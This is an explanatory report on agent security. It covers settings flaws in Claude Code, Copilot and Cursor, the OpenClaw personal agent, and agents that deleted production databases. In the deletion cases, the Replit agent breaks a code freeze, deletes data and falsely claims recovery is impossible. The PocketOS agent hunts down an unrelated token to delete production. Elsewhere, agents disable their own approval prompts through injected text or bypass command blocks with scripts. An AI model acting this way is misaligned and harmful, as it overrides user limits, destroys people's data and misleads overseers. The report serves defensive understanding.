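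GitHub's account from the same month describes two changes to VS Code. The agent could no longer edit files outside the project, and the preview version required the user to confirm any edit to a sensitive file, such as a settings file. GitHub planned to add this confirmation to the standard version soon afterwards.

Leaving the prompts on did not protect users from this flaw, because the agent could turn the prompts off. VS Code's restricted mode did protect them, because it disables Copilot's chat extension in projects they haven't trusted, but it left them without an agent. They could instead run the project in a development container. The agent could still have changed its settings there and stolen whatever the container held, but its commands would not have run directly on the user's computer. The patch stopped the agent from approving its own actions by editing a file, so users could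 keep using it with working prompts.

### Cursor and changes to approved tools

NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) reports that Cursor's agent needed approval to edit an existing hidden configuration file but could create a new one without asking. A project with no tool-server file was therefore less protected than one that had it. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create the missing file and run code. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same flaw for the editor's own settings files.

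Aim Security, which discovered the tool-server flaw, gave a somewhat different explanation from NVD's. SC Media quoted it as saying that Cursor saved a suggested edit and ran the resulting command even if the user then rejected the suggestion. As an interim precaution, users could have created the missing file in advance. This would have triggered an approval prompt if NVD's description is complete, but would not have helped if Aim's is right.

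The safer precaution was to disconnect tool servers that bring in outsiders' text, such as those for chat messages or customer support, though hostile text could still have arrived through the project itself. Cursor also let users list commands that always needed permission, but researchers at the security company BackSlash found four ways to bypass the list, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*.

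Another flaw in Cursor let someone replace a tool after the user had approved it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* explains that Cursor attached the approval to the tool server's name and ignored the server's contents. A colleague, or an intruder using a colleague's account, could add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for the developer to approve it and then change its command. Cursor would run the new command every time the developer opened the project.

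This attack needed more access than a prompt injection. According to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker had to be able to change a branch of the project the user was using or write files on the user's computer. That requirement helps explain the vulnerability's lower score of 7.2.

Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-54136* reports that Cursor 1.3 detects any change to a tool server's configuration, even an added space, and requires approval again. Cursor's release notes did not mention the flaw, so users could not tell from them that the update was urgent. Before this patch, a team could review each configuration change and limit who could make one. A developer could also check the file every time she downloaded new code, but one missed change would have been enough to let an attack through.

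### From private report to public disclosure

The severity scores in this table run from 0 to 10 but come from different versions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little.

| Flaw | Severity | Private report | Patch | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code: unclear warning about hooks (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | 8.8 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025, version 1.0.87 | 29 August 2025 |
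| Claude Code: tool servers started before consent (CVE-2025-59536) | 8.7 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025, version 1.0.111 | 3 October 2025 |
| Claude Code: API key sent before consent (CVE-2026-21852) | 5.3 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025, version 2.0.65 | 21 January 2026 |
| Copilot: agent could disable its prompts (CVE-2025-53773) | 7.8 | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 | 12 August 2025 |
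| Cursor: new configuration file without approval (CVE-2025-54135) | 8.5 or 8.6 | 7 July 2025 | Version 1.3 (29 July 2025) or 1.3.9 | 1 August 2025 |
| Cursor: tool changed after approval (CVE-2025-54136) | 7.2 | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025, version 1.3 | 2 August 2025; researchers' account on 5 August |

SecurityWeek and SC Media report that version 1.3 fixed the first Cursor flaw, while NVD and Tenable give 1.3.9, so anyone still on a 1.3 release earlier than 1.3.9 had good reason to update again.

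The published timelines include no vendor advice to users before the fix. Withholding such advice is common in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers keep a flaw private until the vendor has fixed it, because a specific warning would also help attackers. Users therefore had only general precautions for periods ranging from 13 days (the swapped Cursor tools) to 61 days (the leaked API key).

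Automatic updates shortened the time users remained exposed after each patch. Most Claude Code users could automatically receive the fix for the key leak more than three weeks before the public advisory, while those who updated by hand had no specific reason to hurry until the advisory appeared. Check Point did not publish its full account of the three Claude Code flaws until 25 February 2026. Tenable reports that nobody exploited the two main Cursor flaws before disclosure, but the only reason it gives is that the researchers had reported them privately.

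### Later flaws in Claude Code

The problem in Claude Code continued after the repairs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (November 2025) reports that Claude Code ran Yarn, a program that installs code libraries, before showing the trust prompt. Yarn loaded its own configuration from the project, which could run code. Delaying Claude Code's own settings was therefore not enough if it started another program that read the project before the prompt.

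Claude Code's Linux sandbox had a flaw similar to the one in Cursor. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), dated 6 February, reports that the sandbox failed to protect the project's main settings file if the file did not exist at startup. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

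Another advisory, in March 2026, concerned the trust prompt. Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a hostile project could suppress it by selecting bypass mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) rates this flaw 7.7 and classifies it as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", a description that fits most of these flaws. Version 2.1.53 fixed it.

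Ten releases later, version 2.1.63 had a different bypass. The security company Intruder lists a flaw in which a file in a downloaded project could make Claude Code treat the project as a folder the user already trusted. The attacker had to know or guess the location of such a folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a critique from May 2026, argues that Anthropic patched these flaws one at a time without reconsidering whether projects should supply such settings at all. Adversa sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding fault, but the series of similar flaws supports its argument. *TrustFall* also objects that the trust prompt stopped mentioning code execution in version 2.1. If so, Anthropic weakened its first repair, which was only a clearer warning.

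### Settings outside the agent's reach

The most direct protection is to keep security decisions where neither the project nor the agent can change them. Anthropic stores Claude Code's record of trusted folders in the user's home directory, so a downloaded project cannot supply its own. This does less to stop an agent that already runs with the user's full access, so Codex makes its settings folder in the project read-only.

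Some project settings are useful enough to keep, and the harness can check who supplied them. According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Rules in a separate file for the user's personal settings take effect without this step, unless the file came with the downloaded code.

Products differ on whether a change to a tool server needs new approval. Cursor prompts the user again after any edit. In VS Code, tool servers defined in a project inherit the trust the user gave the whole project and can start without a separate prompt. VS Code's security guide tells users to review these definitions, including changes made by other people, before trusting a project. Prompting after every edit is safer but adds to approval fatigue.

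VS Code can also prompt the user before the agent edits a sensitive file, a protection GitHub was testing in August 2025. According to the guide, this does not cover every change made by a shell command or another tool, and automatic approval modes can skip it. Users who rely on it still need a sandbox that makes the settings read-only.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that a company's administrator sends to every developer's computer, where they override user, project and local files. For a few security-sensitive settings, a value in one of those files still applies if it is stricter. A hostile project therefore cannot remove a company's deny rule by including a looser one, but this works only if the company has written that deny rule.

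Central policies can also be weaker than their names suggest. An administrator using Copilot in VS Code can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, but according to the guide, this does not necessarily mean that a person must confirm each call.

Anthropic recommends that developers building their own agents treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet. It expects attackers to increasingly use other files that agents reload, such as standing instructions and saved memory. Hostile text in one of these files could influence the agent in every new session without changing any permission settings. Deny rules and sandbox limits would still apply, as long as the agent cannot rewrite them.

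## OpenClaw: a personal agent with wide access to its owner's machine

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, run commands, browse the web and use any accounts the owner connects. The flaws in coding agents' settings let outsiders remove default limits, but OpenClaw has fewer limits by default. According to its documentation as of November 2026, sandboxing and approval prompts for commands are both off unless the owner turns them on.

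During 2026 the project tightened several defaults for network access and logins but deliberately left commands unrestricted. Its maintainers want owners to decide how much access to give. That suits an expert who has thought about the risk. But tens of thousands of installations were reachable from the internet, and many of their owners probably didn't intend this.

### How a persistent agent differs from a coding session

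United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* dates OpenClaw's first release to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. After trademark pressure, the project was briefly called Moltbot and then became OpenClaw. In 72 hours in early 2026, it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like.

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects the messaging apps to a language model. When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history and the permitted tools, then calls the model, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The default agent can write code and run programs.

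Suppose a consultant installs OpenClaw on her laptop, connects her email and calendar, and asks it to sort her mail every night. OpenClaw works while she is asleep, whereas a coding session would start with her request and end when the work was done. Anyone who knows her email address can send it text to read. It may also do things she never requested. The United Nations University article describes one agent that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurer's refusal without being asked, and another that set up a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches.

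OpenClaw also remembers conversations for weeks or months. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* singles out this memory as a danger, because a hidden instruction can stay in it and take effect later. If the consultant's agent receives a hostile email on Monday, it might follow the email's hidden instruction on Thursday, when she has no reason to connect its behavior to the email.

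Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which are tools packaged with instructions for using them. Many come from ClawHub, the project's online marketplace. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of security testing for agents, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could upload a skill and that an agent could add skills to itself. A stranger's code could therefore end up on the consultant's laptop without her choosing it.

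Each of these features exists in other software, but OpenClaw combines them. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in one loop.

### Defaults in early 2026

According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, the gateway by default accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. The project recommended an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere, but owners could ignore this advice and open the gateway to the internet.

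The defaults for commands were much looser. An owner could require approval for every command or only for unfamiliar ones, but *OpenClaw Security*, a third-party guide from OpenClaw Playbook, describes approvals as something the owner configures. The main session and the code in add-ons ran outside any sandbox.

One setting could also mislead a careful owner. OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026 warned that commands ran directly on her computer if she chose the sandbox as the place to run them but left sandbox mode off. The security audit, a command that checks the configuration, could flag the mismatch, but she had to know to run it.

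Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, advised owners to set up access controls outside the agent where it lacked its own. For example, they could use a messaging platform's permissions to limit who could post in the agent's channel. OpenClaw's documentation that spring described the software as "both a product and an experiment".

### A flaw that affected local installations too

The main early flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the control page, which owners use to manage the gateway from a browser. A malicious link could make the page send the owner's access token to an attacker, who could then take control of the gateway. Because the owner's browser made the connection, the flaw also affected gateways that accepted connections only from the same computer. Version 2026.1.29, released at the end of January, fixed the flaw.

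*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), an analysis by the security company Hunt.io, reports that the control page also stored keys for several AI services, so an attacker who got in could gain access to those as well. The patch did not reach everyone quickly. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that OpenClaw had no way to update a group of installations centrally and that most administrators had not updated theirs.

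Owners who had turned on the sandbox had a separate reason to update. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, cite CVE-2026-24763, a flaw in how OpenClaw ran commands in Docker containers. It let a logged-in user inject their own commands.

### What changed during 2026

The project closed several gaps in version 2026.2.21, released in February. it-huset's *Phase 3 — Security* reports that OpenClaw began to check each part of a chained command separately, so an unapproved command could no longer run by being chained to an approved one. The control page also enforced device checks even when an owner chose a less secure login option.

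The gateway's login rules became stricter too. MintMCP, which sells security tools for agents, reports that newer releases required authentication by default and generated an access token during set-up. By August, OpenClaw refused connections from other computers unless authentication was working. A command sent to the sandbox now produced an error if the sandbox was unavailable, whereas in February it would have run on the owner's computer.

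Commands still ran without prompts. By the end of May the project had introduced an automatic reviewer for them, but owners had to turn it on. OpenClaw's announcement, *Safer Than YOLO*, left open the possibility of making the reviewer the default later. It described the guiding principle as protecting people "without taking away operator choice".

| Setting | Early 2026 | As of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
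| Network | Gateway reachable only from the same computer | The same on an ordinary installation, but container images accept outside connections |
| Authentication | Not always required | Required for connections from other computers (by August) |
| Private messages from strangers | Depended on the channel's settings | Most channels reply with a pairing code and ignore the message until the owner approves the sender |
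| Commands | Run on the owner's computer, with approvals optional | The same; automatic review available since spring |
| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| New skills | Open marketplace, with scanners available | Open marketplace, with scan results checked during installation |

The network and messaging entries for November come from OpenClaw's *Security* page. According to that page, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and services. If the consultant's agent reads a client's confidential message on WhatsApp, the default settings don't stop it from repeating the message on Telegram.

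OpenClaw loosened one default in a September release. *v2026.9.2* (2026), the release notes, warned that agents with the relevant tools could now read and search the conversations of other agents on the same gateway, including those of other users. The change applied wherever an owner had left the setting blank, so any such owner who upgraded without reading the notes gave her agents more access without deciding to.

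### Counting exposed installations

Estimates of how many installations were reachable from the internet range from hundreds to half a million. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, reports that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages that gave access to credentials and allowed commands to be run. Later counts were much higher.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations reachable from the internet |
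| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, a security ratings company | 40,214, then 135,000 |
| March | A researcher at Cato Networks, using Censys's search engine | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

Part of the increase reflects OpenClaw's growing popularity, but the counting methods also differed. In January Censys searched for control pages by the titles they had under the project's two earlier names, which would have missed any page that already displayed the name OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard's first figure counted instances, which were spread over only 28,663 internet addresses.

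The figure of almost 500,000 is the least reliable. It came from a live search that the Cato researcher ran during an interview, and he said the same check had returned 230,000 a week earlier. Censys's confirmed count at the end of the month was about an eighth of the Cato figure. longform.social argues that the SecurityScorecard and Censys figures can both be sound because they measure different things, but that defence is hard to extend to a single unverified search.

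A reachable control page also does not mean that a stranger could get in, since the page may still have asked for a token. The counts do not show what was on each computer either. Some installations may have been empty tests, while others shared a machine with databases or remote-access software. An installation drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, even if it still has a vulnerable version or a malicious skill.

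SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the OpenClaw deployments it observed to be vulnerable and linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, though such a link does not show that OpenClaw caused the breach. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that the company blamed misconfigured access controls as well as known flaws. Even the lowest of the later counts is strong evidence that thousands of owners had not followed the project's advice to keep the gateway private.

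### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, which describes how it runs such agents internally. OpenAI combines five protections: trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for the agent, and monitoring.

Control services start agents, hold credentials and decide what each agent may do. OpenClaw's control service, the gateway, runs by default on the same computer and under the same user account as the agent's commands, so a hostile command could read the gateway's files. Separating the two prevents an attacker who takes over the agent from also getting the credentials or changing what the agent may do.

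OpenClaw can be configured in a similar way. A session's work can run on a disposable cloud machine while the gateway stays elsewhere and passes requests to the model. The machine receives credentials that expire after ten minutes and holds no long-lived key to the model, GitHub or a cloud account. If the consultant's agent ran a malicious script there, the script could damage that session's work, but there would be no long-lived keys on the machine to steal.

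The Codex sandbox leaves relatively few actions for the automatic reviewer to judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

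On these figures, the user answers three questions instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. The 99% approval rate does not show whether the reviewer made the right decisions. The figures also come from coding work, and a personal assistant that sends email and changes bookings would probably need review for a larger share of its actions, because much of its work takes effect outside the sandbox.

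An agent with a separate identity has its own accounts. 1Password, a password-manager company, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on his main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. He moved it to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and password account, as if it were a new employee. The consultant could do the same and forward only the messages she wants handled. If something went wrong, she could close the agent's accounts without losing her own, and any message it had sent would carry its name.

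Separate accounts also make it easier to review the agent's work. In Kilo's *How I Claw*, a developer describes an agent that proposes changes from its own GitLab account, which he reads before merging. By contrast, Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, quotes an OpenAI engineer whose team's agent can find a bug, write the fix and merge it. Lin also reports that OpenAI's OpenClaw agents have full access to codebases. The separation protects credentials and control services, but a bad code change could still do considerable damage.

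Monitoring helps people notice and investigate such damage, but it is limited to what the software records. OpenClaw's own audit log, for instance, records who acted, the kind of action and its outcome, but not message text or file names. The consultant could see that her agent had sent an email at 3 a.m. but would have to look in the mailbox to find out what the email disclosed.

OpenAI began work on a version of OpenClaw for organisations and later donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that runs the project. Lin's announcement on 29 September described a similar mix of sandboxing, model-based review, detailed permissions and hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. He considered the organisational version ready for internal pilots and acknowledged that most IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw altogether.

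### The case for letting owners choose

In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder argues that each agent is meant for one trusted person, so the agent should be able to do what that person can do. Anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its access, so he advises groups to use separate agents and turn on sandboxing. The software is open source, so an owner who dislikes a restriction can remove it anyway.

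The founder also objects to how researchers tested OpenClaw in *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complains that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical. His objection is only partly convincing, because although the researchers chose to grant administrator rights, an ordinary user who installs OpenClaw also gets an agent with no sandbox and broad access to commands.

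His figures on security reports are a good reason not to count every report as a flaw. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports amounted to a complaint that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do. Closing those reports was sensible, but the design can still harm an owner who doesn't understand it.

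The main difficulty with the founder's argument is that an agent with a trusted owner still reads untrusted text. The consultant may be the only person allowed to give her agent instructions, but strangers write the emails she receives and the web pages it opens. Through prompt injection, that text can make the agent run commands, by default with her access and without asking for her approval. Codex has a sandbox by default and Claude Code has an automatic reviewer, but OpenClaw has neither.

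Reports from users also suggest that many owners did not make an informed choice. Akhond and colleagues searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. One post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging. They also examined 180 reports on GitHub. Most of the weaknesses in both sets involved access control, exposed data, injection or unsafe execution.

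These posts can't show how common each mistake was, because people who write about security on Reddit are not typical owners. The researchers also did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness. Some owners seem to have understood the risks well, since the researchers extracted 543 suggestions from the comments, including narrower access, isolation, human approval and better handling of credentials. Turning the sandbox on by default would help owners who never open the settings a good deal, and these better-informed owners would lose little because they could turn it off.

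A stricter default, with a sandbox that blocks network access, would prevent OpenClaw from running many of the errands people install it for. The automatic reviewer is a more promising default because it interrupts people less, although it would still miss some harmful actions. Under either default, the people who correspond with the owner also have an interest, because their messages are at risk and they did not choose the settings.

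### Risks in a well-configured installation

For stronger protection, OpenClaw's documentation recommends turning on the sandbox for every session, giving it read-only access to the workspace where possible, keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and running the security audit on a schedule. The standard Docker sandbox has no network access and runs without administrator rights. These settings would have protected the consultant's laptop from most hostile commands.

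They would do less to protect her accounts, since an injected instruction could still make the agent send a damaging email. OpenClaw can keep the password itself out of the agent's context by having a proxy supply it. An August version of the documentation claimed that a fully compromised agent's context would then hold "nothing worth exfiltrating". That claim was too strong, since the context could still contain her private messages. The current version notes that services may return sensitive data.

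Memory also remains a weak point. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attacks, many of them aimed at what the agent stores between sessions, on a live installation with four leading models. They concluded that the weaknesses came from the agent's design, not from any one model. OpenClaw now marks text that follows a result from the network as untrusted and keeps it out of the process that forms long-term memories. It does not mark text that arrives through other tools, and long-term memories do not expire.

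Owners have to trust add-ons even when the sandbox is on. Plugins, which extend the gateway, run inside it without a sandbox, so a malicious one could reach everything the gateway holds. ClawHub scans skills for signs that they are malicious, but OpenClaw may install one with only a warning if the scan is unfinished or out of date. The scanner also wrongly marks harmless skills as suspicious. In about a month this spring, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, of which around 460 were authors' appeals against such mistakes.

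IMDA warns that the company supplying the model may also receive private data. An owner can avoid this by running a model on her own computer, and OpenClaw's September release made that easier to set up. But the models that fit on an ordinary laptop are usually weaker and more likely to follow a hostile instruction.

Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* takes the strictest view. The security company considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and doubts that even experienced organisations could configure it well enough for other uses. Such a sandbox would suit research but be of little use to the consultant, who wanted help with her email.

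## Replit and other deletions of production data

A production database holds the live data that a company's customers depend on. It usually runs on a cloud provider's servers, so an agent on a laptop can delete it with one authorised request. Three such deletions became public in 2025 and 2026. All three owners got their data back, two of them because the cloud provider had kept its own copy.

The models made different mistakes, and only one of the users accepted the command that did the damage. In all three cases, though, the agent had or could find a credential that let it delete live data.

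### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service whose agent builds apps from a user's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a project file, replit.md, contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and other actions.

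During the freeze, the agent ran a command that changes the database's structure, and the live data disappeared. SaaStr lists the loss as 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database looked empty. Models produce such explanations when asked, so this is weak evidence of why it ran the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

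The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not recover the data. This was false. On 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already listed database changes as covered by a rollback, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery. The records were real, although heise reports that the app was only a demonstration. It also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

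If Lemkin had believed the false report and given up on recovering the data, the loss could have become permanent. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the report. After a deletion, the provider's recovery page is much more reliable than the agent for checking what data survives.

### Written instructions and enforced rules

Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model blocked commands that violated it. Repeating the instruction did not help. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, while The Register seems to connect them with another problem, the agent's invention of 4,000 records about fictional people. On 20 July, after the deletion, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

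A database account with no permission to change live data would have been an enforced rule, because the database would have rejected the command regardless of what the model had read or concluded. Instructions are a poor safeguard for anything the user cannot risk losing, but they still make mistakes rarer and can express preferences that no permission setting covers, such as keeping changes small.

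The agent also had far more access than its task required. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, and the agent could write to it while developing the app. Lemkin had not realised this. Even an agent that followed every instruction could have damaged live data by running a faulty test.

### Replit's changes

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. This restriction would have prevented the July deletion even though the model ignored the freeze.

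Changes to the database's structure can still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy and applies them only after the user approves. The approval matters because even an ordinary edit, such as renaming a column, can delete the column's data if the user does not confirm the new name when asked.

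Replit also introduced Plan Mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without changing any code. The opening of the announcement, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, calls the ordinary mode Build mode and keeps it as the default. SaaStr points out that a planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze but would not have enforced the freeze. A planning mode enforces its own limit if the harness withholds the tools that make changes, but not if the harness merely instructs the model to plan.

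Separate development and production databases make some work slower. In the Replit forum post *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr asked for the old arrangement back because the agent could correct errors only in the development data. Replit lets users edit production data by hand, which is tedious for a large correction but means a person decides on each change.

### Grigorev's Terraform command

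Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database and servers behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes in detail how it happened.

The platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and he managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever that file lists.

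Grigorev added a second website to his existing platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build it again. He recalls in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Claude Code had started creating them before he could react, because he was running it with the permission checks off. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

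While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the record of the live platform replaced that of the duplicates. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed running the destroy command, saying this would be simpler than deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. He thought this made sense and let it run.

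The command also deleted the automatic snapshots Grigorev had been counting on. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The recovered database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers alone. To get help quickly, he had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake alone produced only duplicates. The loss also required Claude to overwrite the state file, Grigorev to accept the command and the AWS credentials to permit deleting the whole platform. Grigorev blames himself and says he would never have combined those two steps by hand.

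A permission prompt would probably not have saved the platform, since Grigorev saw the command and considered it harmless. The command's text would have been the same whether the state file listed a few duplicate resources or the live database. A list of the resources Terraform was about to delete would have been much more informative. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan himself and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

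### PocketOS and a token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its volume backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

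The agent was doing routine work in staging, an environment for testing changes before release. According to a summary on Bubbles, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes, without requiring confirmation.

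Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were lost too. Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the missing data from its off-site backups.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. The agent's reasons are therefore less certain than the deletion or what the token allowed. Crane blames failures at two vendors. His complaint about the token is fair, since its purpose gave little reason to expect that it could delete a database, but PocketOS had also left it where the agent could read it.

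### Three causes of each deletion

| Case | The model's choice | The user's instruction or approval | The credential's reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Ran a database command during a freeze | Had forbidden changes | An agent doing development work could write to the live database |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Overwrote the state file and proposed deleting everything listed in it | Turned off permission checks and accepted the command | Could delete the whole platform |
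| PocketOS, April 2026 | Searched for a token and deleted a volume to fix a fault in staging | Asked for routine work in staging | A token meant for web domains could delete production volumes |

Better choices by the model could have prevented all three deletions. Closer attention by the user at the moment of deletion would have helped only Grigorev, because Lemkin had already refused permission and the model appears not to have asked Crane. Narrower credentials would have prevented all three deletions even with the same models and users.

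### Production credentials inside a sandbox

A sandbox on a laptop restricts local files and connections, but these databases were on other companies' servers. Suppose the developer with the failing test asks her agent to update her company's live website. The agent needs a cloud credential and a connection to the provider, so she has to allow both in the sandbox. A request to delete the database would go to the same address as the update and use the same valid credential. The provider would then delete the database on its own servers, where the sandbox's file restrictions don't apply.

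A sandbox can still help by keeping the credential away from the agent. If the PocketOS agent had been unable to read files unrelated to its task, it would not have found the token. Blocking connections to Railway would also have stopped the deletion, but it would have prevented any legitimate work there too.

Blocking particular commands is less reliable. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which Codex, prevented from using a delete command, wrote a Python script that deleted the files. Any agent that can write and run programs could do the same. Grigorev concludes that for serious work the agent should have no way to reach production.

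### Narrow credentials and separate accounts

The provider checks what each credential permits, so it can enforce a limit that the laptop cannot. The developer could give her agent a credential that lets it read the production settings but change only the test environment. The agent could then investigate a fault and propose a repair, which she would apply with her own credential. If credentials expire after an hour, an agent is also less likely to find a working one in an old file.

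Putting production in a separate cloud account is safer still, as long as the agent has no credential for it. Grigorev recommends this for larger teams but found it too much work for one person. He gave the new website its own Terraform project but kept both projects in one AWS account. A destroy command in one project should no longer delete the other's resources, but an agent with broad credentials for the account could still reach both.

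### Deletion protection and backups

With deletion protection on, the provider refuses to delete a database until someone turns the protection off. Grigorev enabled it in AWS and added a similar setting in Terraform. Either would probably have interrupted the February command. He acknowledges that anyone with enough access can remove both protections from the command line, and an agent trying to get past the refusal might do so. The protection is therefore much stronger if the agent's credential cannot change the setting.

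Backups limit the damage after every other control has failed. If a company can restore last night's copy after a deletion, it loses a day's data and spends some hours offline. For this to work, the backup has to survive whatever destroys the database. Grigorev and Crane both had recent backups, but the command or request that deleted their data also deleted the backups.

Grigorev now exports a copy every night to separate storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. An automated job also builds a new database from the latest AWS backup and runs a simple query, so he would soon know if the backups stopped working. Because he kept a single AWS account, an agent with full control of it could presumably delete the exported copies too. The agent could not delete a copy in another account if it never received that account's credentials.

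Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database, for seven days by default and up to 28 on its more expensive plans. Users can restore the database to any second in that period. They can also shorten the history to six hours or turn it off, which saves on storage but leaves less time to notice a problem. Rolling back the agent's work restores only the development database, so users have to recover live data with the separate production tool.

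### Damage that these controls miss

An agent with narrow access can still do harm within that access, for example by entering the wrong prices when it is allowed to update them. Separating the development and production databases also does not prevent harm from the code an agent writes. Once a user publishes a Replit app, its code runs against the production database, so a bug could delete customers' records even though the agent itself has no permission to do so.

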